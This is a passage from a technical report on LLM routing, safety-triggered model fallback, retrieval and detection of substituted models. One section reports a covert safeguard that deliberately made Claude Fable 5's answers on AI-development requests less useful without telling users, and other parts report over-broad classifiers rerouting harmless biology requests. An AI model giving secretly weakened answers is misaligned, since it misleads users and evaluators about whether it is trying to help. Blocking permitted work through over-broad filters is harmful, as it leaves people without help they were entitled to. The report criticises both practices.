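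Wang and colleagues built a router that avoids all four patterns. It chooses between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, using another model's internal activity to predict difficulty. It was no more accurate than a random mix of the two at any of the three budgets they report. They conclude that the choice of available models affects accuracy much more than the routing does. Because avoiding the first three patterns brought no measurable gain, they also haven't shown how much those patterns reduce accuracy.

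The company may therefore gain more from a better cheap model than from a better router. Each extra right answer from its strong model now costs 9 cents. If a new cheap model came within 1.6 points of the strong one at the current cheap model's price, each extra right answer would cost about 56 cents, and a router would have little left to improve.

### Collapse onto one model

A router can end up sending almost every question to the same model. According to *The Routing Plateau*, Lai and Ye (2026) found that trained routers tend to collapse onto a small set of preferred models. Suppose the company's router can't tell questions apart, so it gives the cheap model an 80% chance of answering each one correctly and the strong model a 90% chance. Each extra right answer appears to cost 9 cents. If the company is willing to pay 10 cents for one, every question goes to the strong model, and if it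 is willing to pay only 8 cents, every question goes to the cheap one. A bigger budget can therefore send every question to the strong model, including those the cheap one would have answered correctly.

Routers can also learn to send every request to the cheap model because of how developers label the training data. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers to predict which of four Gemma 4 models was the cheapest that could answer a request well. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the requests, and the standard routers learned to choose it every time. They did the same when the researchers replaced the request features with random numbers or shuffled the labels, so the imbalance in the labels was enough to cause the problem.

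The company could easily make this mistake. Its cheap model answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so a router that always picks that model matches 80% of such labels but catches none of the model's 200 errors. Garg and Sagtani recommend penalising some mistakes more than others during training. The company can also separately predict each model's chance of being right and then apply the routing rule, though that won't help if the predictions barely vary. It can quickly spot collapse by counting how many questions each model receives and comparing the router's results with those from sending every question to the model it picks most often.

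### New models, unfamiliar questions and rewording

A router goes out of date when developers release, change or withdraw models. In Wang and colleagues' test, Orca's router sent 30 of the 800 questions to models that neither OpenRouter nor the original provider still offered.

Keeping old models can raise costs and lower accuracy, even while those models still run. In RouterArena, the nearest-neighbour router was built on RouterBench's data, so it chose among models such as Claude v1 and an early GPT-4. It cost about 28 times as much as MIRT-BERT and was 8 points less accurate. Most of that difference probably comes from the models rather than the method, because nearest-neighbour routers do well when they choose from the same models as other routers. Whenever the company considers a new model, it should run that model on its stored questions and retest the router.

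Routers can also misjudge unfamiliar kinds of question. When Wang and colleagues trained their difficulty predictor on all eight categories, it put about 80% of pairs of questions in the right order of difficulty. They also trained versions that each left out one category, and on questions from the missing category the figure fell to 56%, where guessing would get 50%. Much of the drop came from errors in estimating how hard the new category was as a whole. A router trained only on questions about leave and expenses might have the same trouble when staff start asking about a new pension scheme.

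Rewording a question can also change which model answers it. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 420 questions by paraphrasing them, restructuring the grammar, substituting synonyms or adding typing errors. They counted how often each router still picked the same model, and reported low consistency for both commercial and academic routers. But the test was severe, since they told GPT-4o to make "extremely strong and highly disruptive" changes and, when adding typing errors, to leave the text barely readable.

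The measure would also give a perfect score to a router that ignores the question and always picks the same model. A change of model matters to the company only if it changes the answer or the cost. The company could test its own router by collecting the different ways staff phrase the same question and checking whether the answers stay right.

### How much of the oracle gap is real

Lucky guesses can inflate an oracle router's score. Suppose nine models guess independently at a multiple-choice question with four options. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. The oracle router would get credit whenever that happened, but no real router could predict which model would guess correctly.

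*The Routing Plateau* tested how much luck of this kind matters. The researchers collected ten answers to each question from each of nine models, and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its ten answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of its lead over the best router remained. Luck that varies from one run to the next therefore explains little of that lead. The test can't rule out luck that repeats, such as a model that always guesses "B" when it doesn't know.

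Grading errors may matter more, but they can widen or narrow the gap. Garg and Sagtani gave 51,689 questions to their four Gemma models and used one of the four as the grader. The grader marked every model wrong on 17% of the questions. Garg and Sagtani also checked the answers to two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and the medical set MedQA, against the official key.

| Questions | Marked by | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
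|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | AI grader | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU | Answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA | AI grader | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA | Answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the grader gave less than full marks to many answers with the right letter. A length limit had cut off 65% of the answers, so some looked incomplete. On MedQA, it seems to have rewarded the larger models for confident medical prose even when they chose the wrong letter. (The answer-key figures leave out answers from which the researchers' software couldn't extract a letter, up to 12.4% for the smallest model on MMLU.)

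Garg and Sagtani conclude that estimates of what routing could gain are "substantially inflated". The MedQA results support this, but the MMLU results suggest the opposite. A grader that rejects right answers can make questions look impossible and lower the oracle's score, while one that accepts wrong answers can raise it. A gap of 10 to 30 points is therefore too uncertain to treat as a forecast of what a better router could achieve.

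### Where routing is more promising

Routing by topic makes sense when models have different strengths. Among the small models in Li and colleagues' benchmark, some led in maths and others in coding, so recognising the subject of a question helped. Wang and colleagues found little specialisation among their 26 models. A single ability score for each model predicted its results almost as well as a formula that allowed for eight kinds of specialisation. But in SPROUT, an older collection of 13 models, choosing by the source of the question beat choosing by difficulty. These findings are compatible because general-purpose models that differ widely in price probably differ more in overall ability than in their specialities.

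A router may also choose better on a narrow task than on general questions. Switchcraft, Microsoft's router for tool calls, is trained on the kind of request it will handle, so it meets fewer unfamiliar ones. Developers can also often check tool calls automatically, which makes labels cheaper and more reliable. The company's assistant is fairly narrow too, so a few hundred marked questions from the company's own staff would be a better test of a router than another general benchmark.

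### Declined questions and confident errors

None of these tests measures whether the chosen model declines questions it can't answer, or penalises a confident wrong answer more than an admission that it doesn't know. Lu and colleagues measure accuracy, cost, delay, consistency under rewording and how close the router's choices are to the best possible ones. Li and colleagues include questions from SimpleQA, which grades declined questions separately, but they summarise the results as accuracy.

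A router trained on right-or-wrong labels may therefore favour models that guess. If the two small OpenAI models from the earlier SimpleQA comparison cost the same, such a router would pick o4-mini, which was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

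To avoid this, the company should estimate the chance of a wrong answer separately, because a model that isn't right may have declined. The score for each model *m* becomes

$$P_m(\text{right})-k\,P_m(\text{wrong})-\lambda\,c_m$$

with *k*, λ and *c* as before. A question that the model declines still costs whatever the model charged.

The labels for this come from running both models on the company's own questions and recording each answer as right, wrong or declined. The sample should include questions that the policy documents don't cover. The strong model might only invent a more convincing answer to those, and a router scored on accuracy alone would never learn to avoid that.

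## Model switching in deployed products and what users are told

The company can check its logs to see which of its two models answered an employee's question, but someone using a commercial chatbot has to rely on what the provider tells them. Providers switch models when a question looks hard, the user has reached a usage limit, a safety check has stopped the first model, or a fault has occurred. They announce some switches on screen and mention others only in their documentation. When a fault causes the switch, the provider itself may not know about it for weeks.

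### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. The *ChatGPT release notes* called it "a single auto-switching system". It included a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. According to the GPT-5 system card, a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models themselves and which answers they preferred. Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over.

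These models had very different error rates. The table adds the system card's figures for the fast model to the earlier SimpleQA results, all without web access (the last column is calculated by subtraction):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The router therefore affected how often ChatGPT gave a confident wrong answer, as well as how quickly it replied. The gap between the two models was wider on prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, with web browsing available, where an automatic grader found at least one major factual error in 11.6% of gpt-5-main's replies and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's. Users who saw only the name "GPT-5" couldn't tell which rate applied to the answer they got.

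On 12 August, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". It also used the router to send conversations to reasoning models if the user showed signs of acute distress. On 3 October, after retraining the fast model to handle such conversations, OpenAI began sending them to that model instead, even if the user had picked a different non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked", so users who didn't ask might never have found out about the switch.

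OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, on 11 December 2025. After that, their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the aim was "to maximize choice", but its announcement said users could "still" select Thinking, which suggests the option wasn't new. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, which hurt the number of daily users because people preferred speed to better answers. Cost and speed could both explain the change, since reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive.

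The removal probably had little effect on the average answer free users received. If 7% of replies had come from gpt-5-thinking instead of 1%, the share with a major error would have fallen only from about 11.5% to 11.1% at the error rates above. But the removal would mostly have worsened answers to harder questions, and the models had changed by December, so their error rates may have changed too.

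Paying users kept the router for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a settings menu. In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which handled both quick replies and longer reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). A slider set how much the model reasoned. On 14 September, OpenAI stopped automatically switching models based on the difficulty of a request on those two plans, but kept automatic switching for safety.

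Since 7 October 2026, paid plans have used GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat, and OpenAI planned to start moving free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna the next day. According to OpenAI, Plus and Pro users set the reasoning level themselves, and writing "think harder" in a message no longer changes it. OpenAI's help pages still refer to automatic switching for workspaces managed by an employer or university.

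Users now largely make the choice that the router used to make. In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, The Decoder doubts that the new controls will help much, because users largely ignored the old model switcher. Someone who leaves the setting on "Instant" will get quick answers even to questions that the router might have recognized as hard. The router may not have recognized many of them, though, given how poorly commercial routers did against a random mix.

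### Reaching a usage limit

Reaching a usage limit can change the model in the middle of a conversation. In August 2025, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking, after which the mini version answered. On SimpleQA, the smaller model gave far fewer correct answers but was also far more likely to abstain when it could not answer correctly. A user who asked the same question before and after reaching the limit might get an answer the first time and "I don't know" the second.

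GPT-5.3 Instant Mini became the fallback for GPT-5.3 Instant in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini replaced it in July. OpenAI named both in its release notes but left them out of the model menu because they served only as fallbacks. Users therefore couldn't select either one to test its quality before they had to depend on it.

OpenAI has since removed some of these switches. In August 2026, it dropped the limit on text chats for free users, subject to safeguards against abuse, and made GPT-5.6 Luna their default. Luna is the cheapest model in its family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free users now have a weaker model all day instead of being switched to one partway through.

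### Safety checks at OpenAI

Some providers send risky requests to a less capable model as a safeguard. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI uses automatic classifiers to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and reroutes high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that area. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that defensive security work uses much of the same knowledge as attacks, so the company chose to be cautious while it improved the classifiers.

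OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. It acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and people affected could regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access programme. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

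When switching began, only a test version of Codex's command-line program showed users a notice that the model had been switched, though OpenAI promised to extend the notice to its other programs within days. Developers could also find the responding model's name in their request logs. Until the notices arrived, a programmer using another version could easily have mistaken GPT-5.2's answer for GPT-5.3-Codex's and concluded that the new model was disappointing.

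### Fallback from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a similar arrangement. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group. Separate AI classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

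Anthropic said it would tell users whenever it switched them to Opus 4.8, and argued that an answer from that model was far better for them than a refusal. It said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

That average is a poor guide to any particular user's experience. At launch, most requests related to biology or chemistry fell back, so a biology student might have encountered the switch every day and an accountant might never have. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the release "super exciting" but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

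In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to allow more questions about health, symptoms, lab results and education. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. If that figure holds in use, Anthropic now considers most of the requests that used to trigger biology fallbacks safe enough for Fable 5 to answer. The company says it deliberately made the first classifier broad because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Requests about subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

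Later models have their own arrangements, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out:

| Subject of flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Developing frontier language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

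When a switch happens, the user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The less capable model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. One flagged message can therefore lower the quality of later answers on unrelated subjects, and a user who missed the notice might not realise why. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses and they decide what to do next. The classifiers also process files and search results, so something the user never typed may cause the switch or pause.

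### What developers have to disclose themselves

Anthropic's notices appear in its own apps. The company's assistant would instead use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Automatic switching is off by default in the API, and a flagged request is refused unless the developer has configured a fallback.

The developer has to include the fallback in every request, because no setting turns it on for a whole account. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that features such as a "retry" button often build their own requests and can leave it out. An employee might then get an answer from Opus 4.8 the first time and a refusal after pressing "retry".

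The API reports which model answered, but a developer can easily miss it. A marker in the response normally shows where the switch happened, but later turns in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model and carry no marker. When the answer is streamed as the model writes it, there is also no signal of the switch during the stream if the classifier blocks the request before any text appears. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record attached to the finished response, which lists every model that handled the request.

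A log that records only the requested model will name the wrong model after any fallback. Suppose the company requests Fable 5 for 400 questions and Opus 4.8 answers 20 of them. If Opus 4.8 gets 10 of those wrong, the company's records will attribute those 10 errors to Fable 5. The company also has to tell employees about the switch, since Anthropic's notice goes to the software. The assistant should display the model name in the response rather than the one in the request.

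The cost also depends on why a request is blocked. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before any output, but it does charge in the other categories, where it says false positives are least common. It charges separately for the fallback model's answer, at that model's price.

### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that did not switch models. When its classifiers detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. A passage in the model's 319-page system card disclosed this and described the intervention as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

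Labeling the answer "Fable 5" would have been accurate, but the user would still have been misled about whether the model was trying to help. Anyone who read the system card could learn that the limits existed, but nobody could tell whether a particular weak answer was deliberate. Someone testing Fable 5 on this kind of work would have measured its performance with the limits in place.

Critics responded within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that he could lose access to a research tool in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead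 an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, argued that the policy would also hold back medical research that involves AI development. Goldman collected these objections, which are partly about secrecy and partly about limiting such work at all.

Anthropic first defended the safeguard as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of use. After the criticism, it gave a more practical reason for hiding the limits, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives.

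There may well be such a trade-off, but hiding the safeguard also makes the claim about false positives hard to check. A programmer who is mistakenly given a deliberately weakened answer would probably just think the model was bad at the task, and would have no reason to report a false positive.

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. It warned that users might see more false positives. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed it but said dropping the category altogether would be much better.

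### Faults that change the answer

A provider can't tell users about a model switch that it is unaware of. ChatGPT's router failed for part of GPT-5's launch day, so people's judgments of the new model that day partly reflected the failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that it had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

Anthropic described a longer fault in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed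 nothing.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can affect this many people if each of them sends many requests. If each request has an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 36 requests has about a 30% chance of being affected.

Two other faults overlapped with this one and sometimes corrupted answers, for instance by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text. Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports confusing. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the faults is consistent with that, but outsiders can't verify it. The misrouted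 requests still reached Sonnet 4, so a label with the model's name would have been correct throughout.

A fault in a setting can have a similar effect. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two of its settings and mistakenly reduced it at the "Extended" setting too. Until OpenAI restored it on 4 February, subscribers who had chosen Extended to get more reasoning got less than before, although the menu still showed the same model and setting.

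### Detecting a substituted model

Researchers have tried to tell from an API's answers alone whether the model is the one its provider says it is. Asking the model for its name isn't reliable, because it may repeat a name from its training data or its instructions. A single answer doesn't prove much either, since most models give varied answers to the same prompt.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers from an API with many from a reference copy of the model. They use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

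$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are different answers from the reference copy, *y* and *y′* are different answers from the API, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. A bar means an average over pairs. If both sources produce the same mixture of answers, a pair from different sources is on average as similar as a pair from the same source, and the result is close to zero.

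Suppose the reference copy says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and *k* is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. If the API also splits its answers evenly, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the API always says "yes", the result is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The actual test compares longer answers character by character and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

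The test detected a typical alteration to a model 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave a different mixture of answers from the weights Meta had published. A provider can change a model's answers without cheating, by storing the weights at lower precision to save money or by fine-tuning the model, but customers would still want to know.

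The test needs a trustworthy reference copy, which the public can't get for closed models such as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that methods based only on text have difficulty detecting subtle changes to a model or replacements on only some requests. Checking the probabilities a model assigns to its words works better, but many APIs don't provide them. Secure hardware could instead certify which model is running, if providers agreed to use it.

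The company can at least watch for changes by sending its strong model the same questions every week. If the provider replaced that model with one as weak as the cheap model, accuracy on 1,000 questions would fall from 90% to about 80%, which would be obvious. If the provider replaced it on only 5% of requests, accuracy would fall by half a point, which the company would probably miss because ordinary sampling error on 1,000 questions is about one point. Comparing the answers themselves with earlier ones would be more sensitive than comparing scores, but a difference would show only that something had changed.

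### Scores "with fallback"

Fallback also affects what a benchmark score means. A score labelled "with fallback" belongs to a system of at least two models. If the safety check flags a share *f* of the questions, the score is

$$(1-f)\,a+f\,b$$

where *a* is the main model's accuracy on the questions it answers and *b* is the fallback model's accuracy on the flagged ones.

Suppose a check flags 20% of a benchmark's questions. The main model gets 90% of the unflagged questions right and would get 85% of the flagged ones right, while the fallback model gets 70% of the flagged ones right. The same release could then have three different scores:

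| How the evaluator runs the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Main model without the check | 89% |
| Main model with fallback | 86% |
| Main model with flagged questions blocked | 72% |

The score with fallback applies to people who use the product with switching turned on. A developer who uses the API without configuring a fallback will get results closer to the lowest score, with refusals in place of answers. The highest score is the best guide to the main model's own ability, including what it could do if the safeguards failed.

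Anthropic's launch results for Fable 5 on cyberattack tasks came from a mode that blocked responses instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. That is a good result for the classifiers, at least when nobody is trying to evade them, but it doesn't measure the underlying model's skill or how much help a user would get from Opus 4.8 after the switch.

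How much the fallback model contributes depends on the subject. The figure of under 5% of sessions comes from ordinary use and can't be applied to a benchmark. On a set of biology questions in June 2026, a score for Fable 5 with fallback would mostly have measured Opus 4.8. The same test in late August could have given a different score even if Fable 5 hadn't changed, because the classifier flagged fewer requests and Opus 5 had become the fallback. An evaluator should therefore report the date, the fallback model and the share of questions the fallback answered.

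## Using retrieval and routing together

A system that uses both retrieval and routing has to decide whether to search, how much text to fetch and which model should read it, and each choice affects the others.

### Deciding whether to search

The first RAG systems searched for every question. Asai and colleagues' Self-RAG (2023) made the search optional by training a model to write special markers as it answered. One marker triggered a search, and the model used others to rate the retrieved passages and its own answer. Jeong and colleagues' Adaptive-RAG (2024) trained a small classifier to sort questions by complexity, without changing the answering model. Simple questions got no search, moderate ones got one and complex ones got several.

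A simpler method is to ask the model whether it knows the answer and search only if it says no. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) warns that models' answers to this question are unreliable. It describes a more reliable test, Rowen, which rewords or translates the original question and checks whether the answers agree. In *BalanceRAG* (2026), the model answers from memory first, and the system retrieves documents only if that answer falls below a confidence threshold. This costs much less than retrieving every time, though the comparison leaves out the cost of estimating confidence.

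None of these methods suits the company's policy questions, which its models can't answer from memory. The assistant should skip the search only for messages such as "thanks" or "make that shorter".

In current commercial products, the model that answers the question usually decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it depends on established facts. Developers can steer this with instructions and cap the number of searches. OpenAI also lets the model choose, based on the prompt. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of reading the results. The $10 fee alone equals what the company in the running example pays for 1,000 answers from its strong model.

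Models differ widely in how often they choose to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat used web search on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Differences in the providers' instructions explain only part of this variation. OpenAI's o4-mini used search on 634 of the prompts under its own instructions and still used it on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat.

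More searching didn't reliably produce better answers. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and also collected answers with search turned off. An automatic judge rated the answers' factual accuracy out of 5. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat's rating fell from 3.50 to 2.81, but Claude's rose from 3.29 to 3.41. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because its 825 prompts probably include many that didn't need a search. Answers to prompts on which the models chose not to search were rated higher. Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge well when to search, but those prompts may be easier.

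The wording of a question also matters. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested older commercial models on 200 questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the questions about widely known facts. Mistral Small searched on 39 of the 191 news questions with usable results. It got 38 of those right, but abstained on 90 of the other 152 instead of searching.

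More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan used a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, and penalises most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without. Some of the drop may come from searches that didn't find the answer, which score zero. The prompts also differed between products, and all except GPT-5 mini's discouraged unnecessary searches.

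The question "How much annual leave do we get?" contains no time cue, even if the policy changed last month, so the company shouldn't let the model decide whether to search. Developers can control this instead. OpenAI, for example, provides a setting for tool use in each request.

Searching can make a model less likely to decline a question that has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. They report a 12.8% relative fall in correct abstention, but nearly two-thirds of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight models' average abstention rate fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

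For most of these models, the larger problem was the extra computation. Search roughly doubled the computation used per correct response. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, while computation kept rising and the model kept getting worse at abstaining. A cap on searches is therefore sensible, even if a few hard questions need more.

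### Passages or whole documents

Many models can now read a whole policy document at once. This avoids the risk of missing a relevant passage, but it costs more because providers charge for the text a model reads. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) proposed a compromise called Self-Route. The model first receives five 300-word passages and either answers or writes "unanswerable", in which case the system gives it the whole document.

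The table shows average scores on nine sets of questions and summarising tasks. The last column compares the amount of text Self-Route used with the amount needed to read every document in full.

| Model | Whole document | Passages only | Self-Route | Answered from passages | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 77% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 57% | 61% |
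| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 | 35.3 | 74% | 39% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could read only about 16,000 word pieces at a time, far fewer than the longest documents contain, so its figure in the first column understates what reading everything could achieve. All three models are old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

Self-Route is a cascade that gives the model the full document only if the model declines to answer from the retrieved passages. If the model answers wrongly from insufficient passages, the system accepts the answer without opening the document. A model that never declined would therefore get no benefit from Self-Route. GPT-4o declined more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro and scored no lower than when it read every document, while Gemini scored 3.3 points lower. This fits Joren and colleagues' finding that Gemini 1.5 Pro was much more likely than GPT-4o to answer wrongly when its passages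 were insufficient.

Fetching more passages makes every first step more expensive, but fewer questions then need the whole document. Fetching fewer therefore doesn't necessarily save money. The average cost was lowest at five passages.

A system can also choose between passages and whole documents before it retrieves anything, as in *Route Before Retrieve* (2026). In one of the paper's comparisons, this method matched Self-Route's score of 0.46 but used whole documents for 26% of questions instead of 50%. Always using whole documents scored 0.48, and always using passages scored 0.44.

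Giving the model whole documents would help the company answer the question about changed hours, because the leave policy probably contains all four rules needed. It would help less with the question about who can approve a £3,000 expense, because the system must first search for the employee's department. The model would also still give the wrong number of days if it read all of a superseded handbook.

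### Choosing a model after retrieval

Most routers choose a model based only on the question. That can be a problem in a RAG system because the retrieved passages change what each model can answer. *Query Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which adding the same documents changed a Qwen model's answer from wrong to right and a Llama model's from right to wrong. A router trained on the models' answers without documents would have picked Llama.

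Training the router on questions without retrieved passages would be almost useless for the company. Both models would fail on those questions, so the router would learn nothing about which model reads policies better or which one invents an answer when the right passage is missing.

Zhang and colleagues' router, RAGRouter, represents what each model knows by a vector $v_k$. For each question, it computes a second vector, $v_f$, from the passages, how they relate to the question, and what it has learned about that model's ability to use passages. Adding them gives

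$$v'_k=v_k+v_f$$

which represents what the model can answer with those passages. The router picks the model whose combined vector is most similar to the question's vector. In training, it learns from answers that each model gave with and without passages.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGRouter with 15 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. It averaged 64.5%, while the best single model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 60.9%. Four trained routers that did not use the passages averaged between 56.7% and 61.2%. The best of these, GraphRouter, had the same score as Llama 3.3 70B in five of the seven test settings, so it probably sent almost every question to that model. An oracle router would have averaged 76.8%, so RAGRouter achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement over Llama 3.3 70B.

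The benefit of reading the passages is hard to separate from the benefit of better training. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 1.0 point when they removed the component that compares the passages with the question, and by 2.2 points when they removed the training method that contrasts successful models with unsuccessful ones. The gain also depends on which models are available. With only the small models, RAGRouter beat the best small model for each dataset by just 0.7 points.

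*RAGCompass* (2026) runs five retrievers on every question, then uses a small router to choose which retriever's results go to the answering model. This router scored 7.70 points higher than always using the best single retriever. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model that was simply asked to choose, gained only 0.20 points. It picked the first set of results 51.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without bias. The company would probably do better to train a small classifier on its own marked questions than to ask a general model to route them. RAGCompass needs five searches per question, but the answering model still runs only once.

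### Wrong answers in the combined system

So far, each of the company's two models has had a fixed accuracy, 80% for one and 90% for the other. Suppose instead that their accuracy depends on the passages they receive, and that the retriever finds sufficient context for 85% of the 1,000 questions. Of the other 150 questions, 100 aren't covered by the documents, and the search fails to find sufficient context for 50.

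With sufficient passages, the strong model gets 96% right and the cheap one 92%, and the rest of their answers are wrong. Without them, neither model is ever right. The strong model answers wrongly 30% of the time and the cheap one 70%, and otherwise they decline. If the strong model handles everything, the results are

$$\text{right}=0.85\times0.96=81.6\%$$

$$\text{wrong}=0.85\times0.04+0.15\times0.30=7.9\%$$

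The table compares this with three cheaper options. The second and third rows both send 70% of questions to the cheap model.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | 81.6% | 7.9% | 10.5% | $10.00 |
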